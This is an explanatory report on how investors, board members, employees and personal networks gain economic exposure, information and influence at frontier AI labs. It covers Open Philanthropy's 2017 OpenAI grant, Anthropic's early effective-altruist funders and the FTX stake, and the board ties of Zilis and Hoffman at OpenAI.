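# How outsiders gain access to frontier AI labs through investment, hiring and personal networks

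## What access to a frontier AI lab consists of

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. As of December 2026, the five companies usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI unit. They decide, mostly in private, what the most capable models will do, how fast to build the next ones and who may use them. Outsiders gain access mainly by investing, being hired or knowing someone who works there.

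A fund that tripled its money on a lab's shares has a different kind of access from an outside tester who has read the lab's unpublished safety results. Economic exposure means holding a stake that gains or loses value with the lab. Information access means regularly seeing the lab's non-public plans, finances, methods or models. Influence is the power to change the lab's decisions through votes, contracts, board seats, work or advice.

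### Money, information and influence come apart

Google's stake in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, appears to give it economic exposure and very little else. The size of the stake was secret until 2025, when New York Times reporters read it in court documents. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and owned 14 percent of the company, with a cap of 15 percent. Google held non-voting shares, which carry a full economic claim but no ordinary vote. It had no board seat and no right to send a board observer, who may attend board meetings and see the papers but may not vote.

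The British merger authority examined Google's partnership with Anthropic, and its *Full text decision* lists several ties besides the non-voting shares. Google had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It supplied Anthropic with computing power and distributed Anthropic's models through its own cloud service. It also had consultation rights, including a right to advise and address Anthropic. These rights are much weaker than a vote, but they are more than the share class alone would suggest.

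Outsiders can also have information about a lab without power over it. Many investors in private companies negotiate information rights, a contractual claim to non-public financial or business information, typically quarterly accounts and the annual budget. A fund with 1 percent of a lab and such a clause would learn how much the lab spends on computing and how long its cash will last well before the newspapers do, but it could not change either figure.

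A board observer is in a similar position but receives better documents. For example, under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the computer scientist Zico Kolter attends the board of OpenAI's operating company as a non-voting observer. Kolter has more power than that role suggests, because he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the operating company's directors, and chairs the foundation's safety committee.

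Researchers can influence a lab without owning shares in it. Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI, who published the first GPT model in June 2018, did more to shape the company's models than any investor of the period, with or without a vote. They had no OpenAI shares because it was then a nonprofit and did not create a for-profit subsidiary until 2019. They chose to train one network on a large body of unlabelled text and then adjust it for particular tasks, which set the direction for most of what OpenAI built later and much of what its rivals built.

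The three overlap. Early knowledge of a lab's revenue is worth money to anyone who can trade on it or plan around it. A lab may still return calls from a shareholder with no votes if it will need that shareholder's money again next year, though nothing in the share contract provides for this. Formal rights therefore give the minimum access an outsider has, but they are a poor guide to how much more it may have.

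### How a private company decides who gets in

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company without its consent, but someone buying shares in a private company needs the company's consent at nearly every step.

A private company raises money by selling new shares in rounds. It picks the investors for each round and negotiates with them, so two investors who pay the same price may get quite different rights. The company then enters the new holders in its share register, its record of who holds its shares. A buyer who is not on the register is not a shareholder, regardless of how much they paid or who took the money.

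Outsiders could get around this by buying from existing shareholders, so companies impose transfer restrictions, which allow shares to be sold only with the company's consent. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have warned buyers that they treat sales without that consent as void. Companies restrict sales partly because they want to know who owns them and partly for a legal reason. US law requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting publicly once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (the legal term for wealthy or professional investors). Outside buyers count towards these limits, while staff who received their shares as pay mostly do not.

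A special purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company set up to pool several investors' money and hold one investment for them. It appears on the lab's register as a single holder. The investors own pieces of the SPV, not of the lab, so they have economic exposure to the lab but normally no vote in it and no right to information from it. The organiser usually takes a fee.

Staff hold shares that they cannot freely sell, but they need cash for expenses such as mortgages. Companies commonly address this with a tender offer, a sale they organise in which staff and early holders can sell shares. The company sets the price and limits how much each person may sell. It also picks the buyers, so a tender offer gives it another chance to choose its investors.

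Owning shares in a private company gives an investor little information about it. The company's accounts go to the investors who negotiated for them, usually the bigger ones. A board seat gives the most access, because a director reads the board papers, questions the managers and votes. But a director owes duties to the company and is not free to use what the board discusses for the benefit of an outside fund. A board observer receives the papers but cannot vote, and the board can commonly ask the observer to leave while it talks to its lawyers.

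Labs are as selective about whom they hire as about who invests, but they give employees more access. An engineer who works on an unreleased model sees things that no investor's contract would cover. Labs have also recently begun to let in a few people who are neither investors nor staff. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent employee-level access in September 2026.

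Two of the five labs are public benefit corporations, which are companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects.

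The balancing duty gives the public little access to the companies. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so people who are affected by the models but own no shares cannot bring such a suit. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### Who can buy into which lab in December 2026

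Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are part of listed companies, Alphabet and Meta, so anyone can invest in them, but only by buying shares in the whole parent company. A share of Alphabet is mostly a stake in search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing, and only partly in DeepMind. The founders of both companies hold shares with ten votes each, so an ordinary shareholder gets financial exposure and published accounts but almost no say in how the company is run.

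Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, was a private company until February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it was buying it. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, so members of the public can now own part of xAI by buying SpaceX shares. Just before trading began, ABC News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX is about to make its debut on Wall Street* (2026) reported that the company was offering 555.6 million shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total.

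Musk kept control of SpaceX after the sale. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board. Musk holds most of those shares, and according to ABC News, only he can remove himself as chief executive.

Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange after an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) at $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the size of the sale at $81.3 billion. The next day, Anthropic (2026) gave a total of about $93.5 billion, which included 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had exercised an option to buy. That total is larger than either figure reported for SpaceX's sale, which were about $75 billion at its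 debut and the $85 billion that Ma gave in September. The public's shares carry votes, but the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters through a company, and a trust elects most of the board.

That leaves OpenAI as the only one of the five that the public cannot buy into on an exchange. On 8 June 2026 it announced a first step toward a listing: it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration papers. It added that a listing might be a while off because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

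In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing. In the interview that Ma reported, he cited safety, saying that OpenAI has to be free to take decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" to acquire many new ones. His argument may have some merit, but Ma also cited a June New York Times report that the market was a main consideration, since SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. And Anthropic, which makes much the same claims about its mission, went public two months later under rules that prevent the new shareholders from outvoting the founders. A company might reasonably wish to avoid the disclosure and daily share price that come with a listing, but a listing need not bring outside control.

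OpenAI's own ownership shows how far votes and money can drift apart. When it reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the operating company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47. The foundation alone appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. Microsoft, with the slightly larger stake, appoints none. (The percentages date from the reorganisation, and as a private company OpenAI has no duty to keep them up to date.)

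### What the public can find out, and what it can't

Most of what outsiders know about access to these labs comes from a handful of sources, and securities filings are the best of them. Anthropic's filing shows how much they add. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) published a notice of a few sentences saying that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. The notice included no accounts, list of owners, price or number of shares. The public version of the draft followed on 26 October with 33 exhibits, many of them previously private contracts.

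*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights terms including the chipmaker Broadcom's financing of Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash, and Google's right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Terms like these show who has power over a lab better than its list of shareholders does. Anthropic had no duty to publish any of them while it was private.

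Before October, outsiders had to guess who owned how much of Anthropic. Amazon, another large investor, did not disclose its percentage. In June, Fortune (2026) reported estimates, based on Amazon's own accounts, that its stake was in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms. The estimated value was roughly $135 billion to $160 billion, or 14 to 17 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. The preliminary filing then projected that Amazon would hold 14.7 percent after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The new shares reduce existing holders' percentages, so Amazon's stake before the offering would have been higher than 14.7 percent, roughly in line with the earlier estimates.

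Filings can still leave the terms of a deal unclear. Rijo also found a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake among the exhibits, which is hard to reconcile with a projected stake of 14.7 percent. Perhaps the cap counts only some kinds of shares or applies from a different date; the explanation would be in the contract's definitions. Companies also file only material contracts, and the SEC's rules let them redact some of the terms.

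The public record on unlisted companies is patchier and depends on chance. Google's 14 percent stake became public because the US Justice Department had sued Google over its search business and had at one point wanted it to sell its holdings in AI companies. Competition authorities can demand documents that nobody else can get, but they publish only a summary with the commercially sensitive parts removed. Press reports fill some gaps, often relying on anonymous sources who may have an interest in the story, as with the price of xAI. Employment data from sources such as professional networking sites can show that someone left one lab for another in a given month, but not who recommended them or what they knew when they left.

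The biggest gaps in the public evidence are private contracts and informal conversations. Side agreements between a lab and one investor, and the names of the people behind an SPV, seldom become public without a lawsuit or a stock market listing. Conversations leave even less evidence. It is public that Google had a right to advise Anthropic, but only the people involved know whether it used that right, on what subject, and whether anyone at Anthropic changed their mind as a result. The evidence also comes disproportionately from companies that were sued or chose to go public, so a quiet investor in a private lab that stayed out of court may have had just as much access and left almost no trace of it.

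## Early money from effective altruist circles: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and FTX

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them came to think that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and the movement's donors began funding work to prevent that.

Some of the same donors also funded AI labs, giving to OpenAI in 2017 and investing in Anthropic from 2021. Several already knew the people they were funding.

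### A $30 million grant and a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to sell, and Open Philanthropy's public explanation, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), states that the grant was not an investment. Open Philanthropy instead got a board seat, which went to its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director took joint charge of overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings.

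OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. It wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it expected that OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought nobody could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it seemed better to be on the inside and able to react. Open Philanthropy considered the money secondary and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky meant to use his position to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future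 policy problems and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal relationships in two sentences near the end of its explanation. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its view of which labs led the field was based largely on its technical advisers' opinions. It did not say which advisers it had relied on. Amodei and Christiano may not have been among them, but if they were, OpenAI's own employees may have helped Open Philanthropy decide that OpenAI was worth funding.

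Outsiders know about these ties because Open Philanthropy published them. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such disclosures in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. It also took down most of its old ones, partly because it felt that some of them intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees, but it left the OpenAI disclosure up. Similar ties behind later grants would be much harder for an outsider to find.

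Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), so he stayed on after the three years of funding ended. The seat gave him a vote, access to the board's papers and a reason to visit the offices. He was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. He left in the same year that Dario and Daniela Amodei started a competitor. Karnofsky had married Daniela by then.

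It is hard to tell what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether it led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and to review it thoroughly at the end of the term. It does not appear to have published a review. OpenAI did a good deal of alignment research in those years, but Amodei and Christiano were already there when Karnofsky arrived and might well have done it anyway. Outsiders would also have no record of a director privately talking colleagues out of a bad idea. OpenAI's commercial turn went ahead in any case. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

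The grant had critics from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post written soon after the announcement, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI had little use for the money and was really getting a public endorsement from a respected funder of AI safety work. By Hoffman's count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The argument depends on OpenAI being rich. It looked rich in 2017 because its backers had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received only about $130 million in total donations. Open Philanthropy gave nearly a quarter of that, so its money probably did matter, though its endorsement may have mattered too.

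### Who paid for Anthropic's first year

Dario Amodei began looking for investors early in 2021. He approached Jaan Tallinn, among others, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and had funded AI safety projects for years, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Анthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Forbes' reporting. Tallinn led the round. Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million and named four other participants: James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

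Moskovitz's fortune paid for Open Philanthropy, which Dario Amodei had advised and Daniela Amodei's husband helped to run. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, is a foundation that grew out of effective altruist groups. Tallinn had been giving money to the small field in which the founders worked. The announcement gives no reason for McClave's or Schmidt's investment, and Schmidt was a technology investor with interests well beyond this movement. The round's leader and at least two of the four others therefore came from the same circles as the founders.

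Some of Anthropic's founders had long shared the movement's interests. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car ride discussing how to find out which charitable causes did the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

Ordinary venture capitalists were not keen. QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), a copy of a Forbes profile, describes a company with no public product and no revenue that wanted to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told Forbes that AI "was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. As a founder, she has an interest in remembering the early days as lonely, but the list of investors supports her account, since none of the named participants was a conventional venture capital firm.

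The investors got some access to Anthropic's board. Moskovitz was a non-voting observer, and Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, held a full seat until 2024. Open Philanthropy had already placed a director at OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, in 2017.

### The FTX stake, from purchase to auction

Anthropic's next round was much larger and depended heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. He led the $580 million round, which Anthropic announced in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees. Two of his closest colleagues also invested: Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX engineer. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again.

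FTX itself paid $500 million, which would be about 86 percent of the round. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that FTX bought the shares in 2021 through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay. If that date is right, Anthropic had the money for some months before it announced the round.

Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that he had noticed some warning signs about Bankman-Fried, so Anthropic gave him non-voting shares for his $500 million and kept him off the board. Amodei gave this account after FTX had collapsed, when any founder would have wanted to sound cautious. Still, FTX does not seem to have had any part in running Anthropic, which fits his account.

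FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Anthropic shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to sell FTX's assets to repay customers and other creditors. By early 2024 the stake was about 7.8 percent of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Interest in AI had sharply raised the stake's value, and the estate asked the court to approve a sale procedure in advance so that it could choose when to sell.

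Anthropic did not run the sale, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, citing CNBC, reported that the company's founders had the right to reject buyers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia. An unnamed source in the CNBC article, which Newsio reprinted, said that Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

Anthropic had no such security objection to Abu Dhabi. In March 2024 the FTX estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million. The biggest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has ties to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment funds. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, citing court documents, put ATIC's purchase at 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street took nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity took a little over $44 million.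 Other state funds invested in Anthropic later.

Three American foundations bought shares for a different reason, hoping for a voice in how AI companies behave. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reported that the Ford Foundation put in $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they got just under 250,000 shares, less than 1 percent of the sale.

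The buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares also had little to bargain with. An investor in a new round can ask the company for information rights or a board observer in return for its money. In this sale the money went to FTX's creditors and none went to Anthropic, so Anthropic had no obvious reason to offer the buyers anything beyond the shares.

The estate sold the rest within a few months for roughly $450 million, which brought the total to about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. FTX's creditors did better than most people had expected in 2022, but most of the profit on Bankman-Fried's investment went to the people who bought the shares at auction. The March price valued all of Anthropic at about $17 billion. When the company listed in November 2026, Pollard put its valuation at $1.5 trillion, nearly 90 times as much, though a holder's gain was smaller because new share issues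 in between would have diluted the stake.

### Patient money, or friends overseeing friends

A sympathetic account of these deals is that people worried about AI supplied money when few others would, and did not press for a quick return. Open Philanthropy could expect no financial return from its grant. Anthropic said in its 2021 announcement that it would focus on research for the time being, which would have deterred many funds that needed sales.

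The FTX money does not fit this account well. It was the largest of the three sums, it came from a company that could not repay its own customers, and a court-supervised estate was selling the shares within about three years. The shortage of other money also ended soon. Amazon said in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary. By the end of 2023, Anthropic no longer needed investors who shared its worries. It had needed them for perhaps two and a half years, though its survival as an independent lab may have depended on that period.

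Patient investors also don't always get what they invested for. Moskovitz told the New York Times in November 2026 that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn went further, telling the BBC in December that the training process "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

Anthropic has done neither. Two of its first investors, one of them a former board observer, are now making their case through newspapers and broadcasters like anybody else. If they hoped in 2021 that investing would give them a way to slow AI development, it did not. They may have wanted something different, such as a well-funded team doing safety research, and they could claim some success there.

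The less friendly account is that a small group of friends and relatives chose its own overseers. The 2017 grant strongly supports this account. Karnofsky, the new director with special responsibility for safety, lived with two of the researchers whose work he would oversee and was about to become one's brother-in-law. People from the same group later took roles at Anthropic. When the company set up the trust that now elects most of its board, its leaders picked the first five trustees and announced them in 2023. One was Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate. Anthropic later hired Karnofsky as well, as Fortune reported in February 2025.

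Open Philanthropy saw the closeness partly as an advantage. Its grant explanation lists the "informal relationships" between the two organisations among the things that would help them talk productively. This is reasonable, because people tell a housemate things they would leave out of a board paper. But oversight sometimes means voting against someone or sacking them, and a friend may do that later than a stranger would, or not at all.

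The word "overseers" overstates the power of most of these people, who could not have forced either lab to do anything. Karnofsky had one vote on a board. Moskovitz had none, and neither did FTX if Amodei's account is right. The best-known case of a director from this network using real power came in November 2023, when Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and three other OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Even a voting majority could not keep him out once the staff and the main investor had taken his side. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

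The two accounts are compatible, at least for Anthropic's first round. If hardly anyone outside a small community believed that AI was both powerful and dangerous, a founder who wanted investors with that belief had to look inside the community, and would mostly find people he knew or had heard of. The choice of directors and trustees is harder to excuse this way. Although Anthropic had few willing investors in 2021, it could surely have found qualified people without close personal ties to the founders or their relatives.

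### What the circle still holds, and where staff money is going

Tallinn's shares have made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from a sale. Their spokesman declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit, so the public cannot tell who decides when to sell one of the oldest holdings in Anthropic, or who would benefit from a sale.

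Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, along with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main channels through which the new AI fortunes would probably reach charities. The organisation, which was funding an AI lab ten years ago, may soon be distributing money that people made at one.

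Much of that money would come from ordinary staff as well as founders. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares, at up to three to one under the terms for early staff. It later offered new employees a smaller match, according to its careers page: one to one on up to a quarter of their share grant. The matching contract became public in October 2026, when Anthropic filed it with the other exhibits that Rijo went through.

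The other shareholders bear the cost of the charitable giving. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's accounts included a large non-cash expense for it, meaning that no money was paid out.

The sums are very large on paper. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in company matches. That is about $2.30 from the company for every dollar from staff, as one would expect if most of the pledged shares belong to people on the older, more generous matching terms. The remaining $80 billion of TechCrunch's $156 billion total is the value of shares that Anthropic has promised to its own charitable fund.

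The seven founders have separately said that they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Their promise is voluntary and can be revoked (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Charities have received little of this so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price fell 13 percent on the second day of trading. Owning shares would not necessarily give a charity a say in the company, since two charities that already hold some have signed their votes over to Dario Amodei.

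Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made large promises to effective altruist groups in 2022, and after FTX failed, the bankruptcy estate tried to recover money the fund had already paid out. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites the argument that donations from Anthropic staff would be safe from such claims because they earned their shares legitimately. That seems right for money already received, but a charity that has hired people in expectation of next year's donations could still lose that funding if Anthropic's share price falls.

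Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it hesitated to be any organisation's dominant funder, partly because the organisation could end up "accountable primarily to us". Donations from Anthropic staff come from many people who will not all want the same things, but their wealth depends on one company. If an AI safety group relied on these donations and successfully campaigned for Anthropic to slow down, it might well reduce its own budget.

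## Personal ties at the top of OpenAI: Zilis, Hoffman and Altman's own investments

Other OpenAI directors besides Holden Karnofsky had close ties outside the boardroom. For part of his term, he served with Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who worked for Elon Musk and later had children with him, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who was also a director of Microsoft. (Reid Hoffman is not the blogger who criticised Karnofsky's grant.) Sam Altman partly owned companies that wanted OpenAI's business.

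Much of the detail came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken money meant for a charity and used it to build a business. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of both men, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers for each side showed the jury private texts and emails, spanning years, that helped their case, and questioned the people who had written them.

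### Zilis, Musk and the flow of information

Zilis began advising OpenAI in 2016. Brockman had offered her the job of chief operating officer, but OpenAI had no products yet, so she advised it unpaid for ten hours a week instead, according to Local News Matters. She met Musk through OpenAI and went on to work for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

In August and September 2017, OpenAI's founders spent weeks arguing about how to pay for the computing power they needed. Zilis talked to all of them, and she often told Musk and one of his aides what the others were thinking. The others also gave her awkward messages for Musk, because she could wait to deliver them until he was in the right mood, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

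Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start to distance herself, and added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. WIRED's *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk's OpenAI Insider* dates the text to 16 February. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and wrote that he would "actively try to remove three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla" and expected others to follow of their own accord. In another exchange the day he resigned, Zilis suggested that he might be able to get Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

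Altman later invited Zilis onto the board. She joined in 2020 according to the trial reports, but the court's summary of her earlier complaint gives March 2019. Altman must have known she was close to Musk, since the founders had relied on her to reach him. He presumably did not know about the texts.

Late in 2020 Musk offered to be Zilis's sperm donor, and she had twins in 2021. She had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not tell the board who the father was. In July 2022, when Business Insider was about to publish the story, she told Altman and Brockman, though Brockman testified that he had learned it from the press.

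The board then had to decide whether Zilis could stay. Brockman testified that she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic. She told the court that they had had a brief romance years earlier, around the time they met. Some directors wanted her to go, but Brockman and Altman voted to keep her. Brockman said they did so because they trusted her "to keep the [Musk] conflict under control". They seem to have seen her tie to Musk as both useful and risky.

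Zilis resigned in March 2023, the month Musk started xAI. She texted a friend that his "effort has become well known" and that there was nothing to be done "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort". *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she was "bummed" to leave and that the friend suggested Musk put her on xAI's board instead. She later held a senior role at xAI.

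OpenAI's lawyers argued that Zilis was a covert liaison who kept working for Musk from inside the board, and that she knew of his plans for a rival before the public did. The resignation text gives some support to the second claim. It describes the effort as having "become" well known, so she had probably heard about it before then.

Zilis said that passing information to Musk was "certainly not" part of her role as a director, and that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him after joining the board. She said she sent the 2018 text to find out whether Musk still wanted to be involved. The question was reasonable, because he had stopped his quarterly donations in 2017 but kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020. Musk's side presented her as a director who had come to share his worry that OpenAI was abandoning its mission.

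The text is good evidence that Zilis meant to keep Musk informed in 2018, when she was an adviser with no seat on the board. It is weaker evidence about what she did as a director two or more years later. CNN reporter Gold took a broader view of the exhibits in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, describing her as in effect a conduit between the two sides until 2023. But she approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment that year, the deal that Musk says "stole the charity", so she does not seem to have voted on his instructions. Her vote does not show what she told him in private.

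On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk came to court with "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, but the jurors did not reach that question, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

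What Musk learned about OpenAI at the time may even have hurt him in court, by making it harder to argue that he had found out only recently. OpenAI's lawyer took Zilis through documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary, considered investing in it and declined while calling himself "supportive in spirit".

### Hoffman's seats at Microsoft and OpenAI

Reid Hoffman's ties were public from the start. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and OpenAI's in March 2018, and he sat on both for five years. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, he owed a director's duties to both companies. His part in the deal is unclear, but even if he kept out of both votes, he was in a position to know how much OpenAI needed the money and how much Microsoft wanted the technology.

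Hoffman was also a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection, which built its own models and a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's. He left OpenAI's board about a year later, in March 2023.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Companies count as competitors if an agreement between them not to compete would break antitrust law. Nobody has to prove that the overlap did any harm, because Congress wanted to remove the temptation to collude before anyone acted on it. The statute doesn't limit the rule to publicly traded companies, although Fortune (2023) reported that it does and that the rule therefore doesn't cover OpenAI or Inflection.

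The ban has exceptions for small companies and small overlaps, which the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission list in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Musk's case. The ban applies only if each company has more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than $4,855,900 or less than 2 percent of its total sales, or if both companies' competing sales are less than 4 percent of their totals. These dollar amounts were in force at the time; the government adjusts them every year. A director whose companies become competitors after the appointment has a year to leave one of them.

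Musk's lawyers brought a section 8 claim over Hoffman and over Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department took no side on the facts but supported a broad reading of the law. They argued that a company cannot avoid the ban by sending an agent or calling its representative an observer. They also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim, since the person may do the same thing again or the rival may still hold information it gained. The commission voted unanimously for that position, as the law firm Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* (2025) pointed out, with the support of the Republican Donald Trump had picked as its next chairman.

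At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about the two Microsoft figures, Hoffman and Templeton, according to Fortune (2025), but she dismissed the claim a month later. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she reasoned that a defendant who stops only after someone sues can still face a ruling, but that a plaintiff must have a current or threatened injury on the day he files. Hoffman had left more than a year before the filing, and Templeton four months before it. Musk's lawyers cited press interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving, but she did not think that made his return likely.

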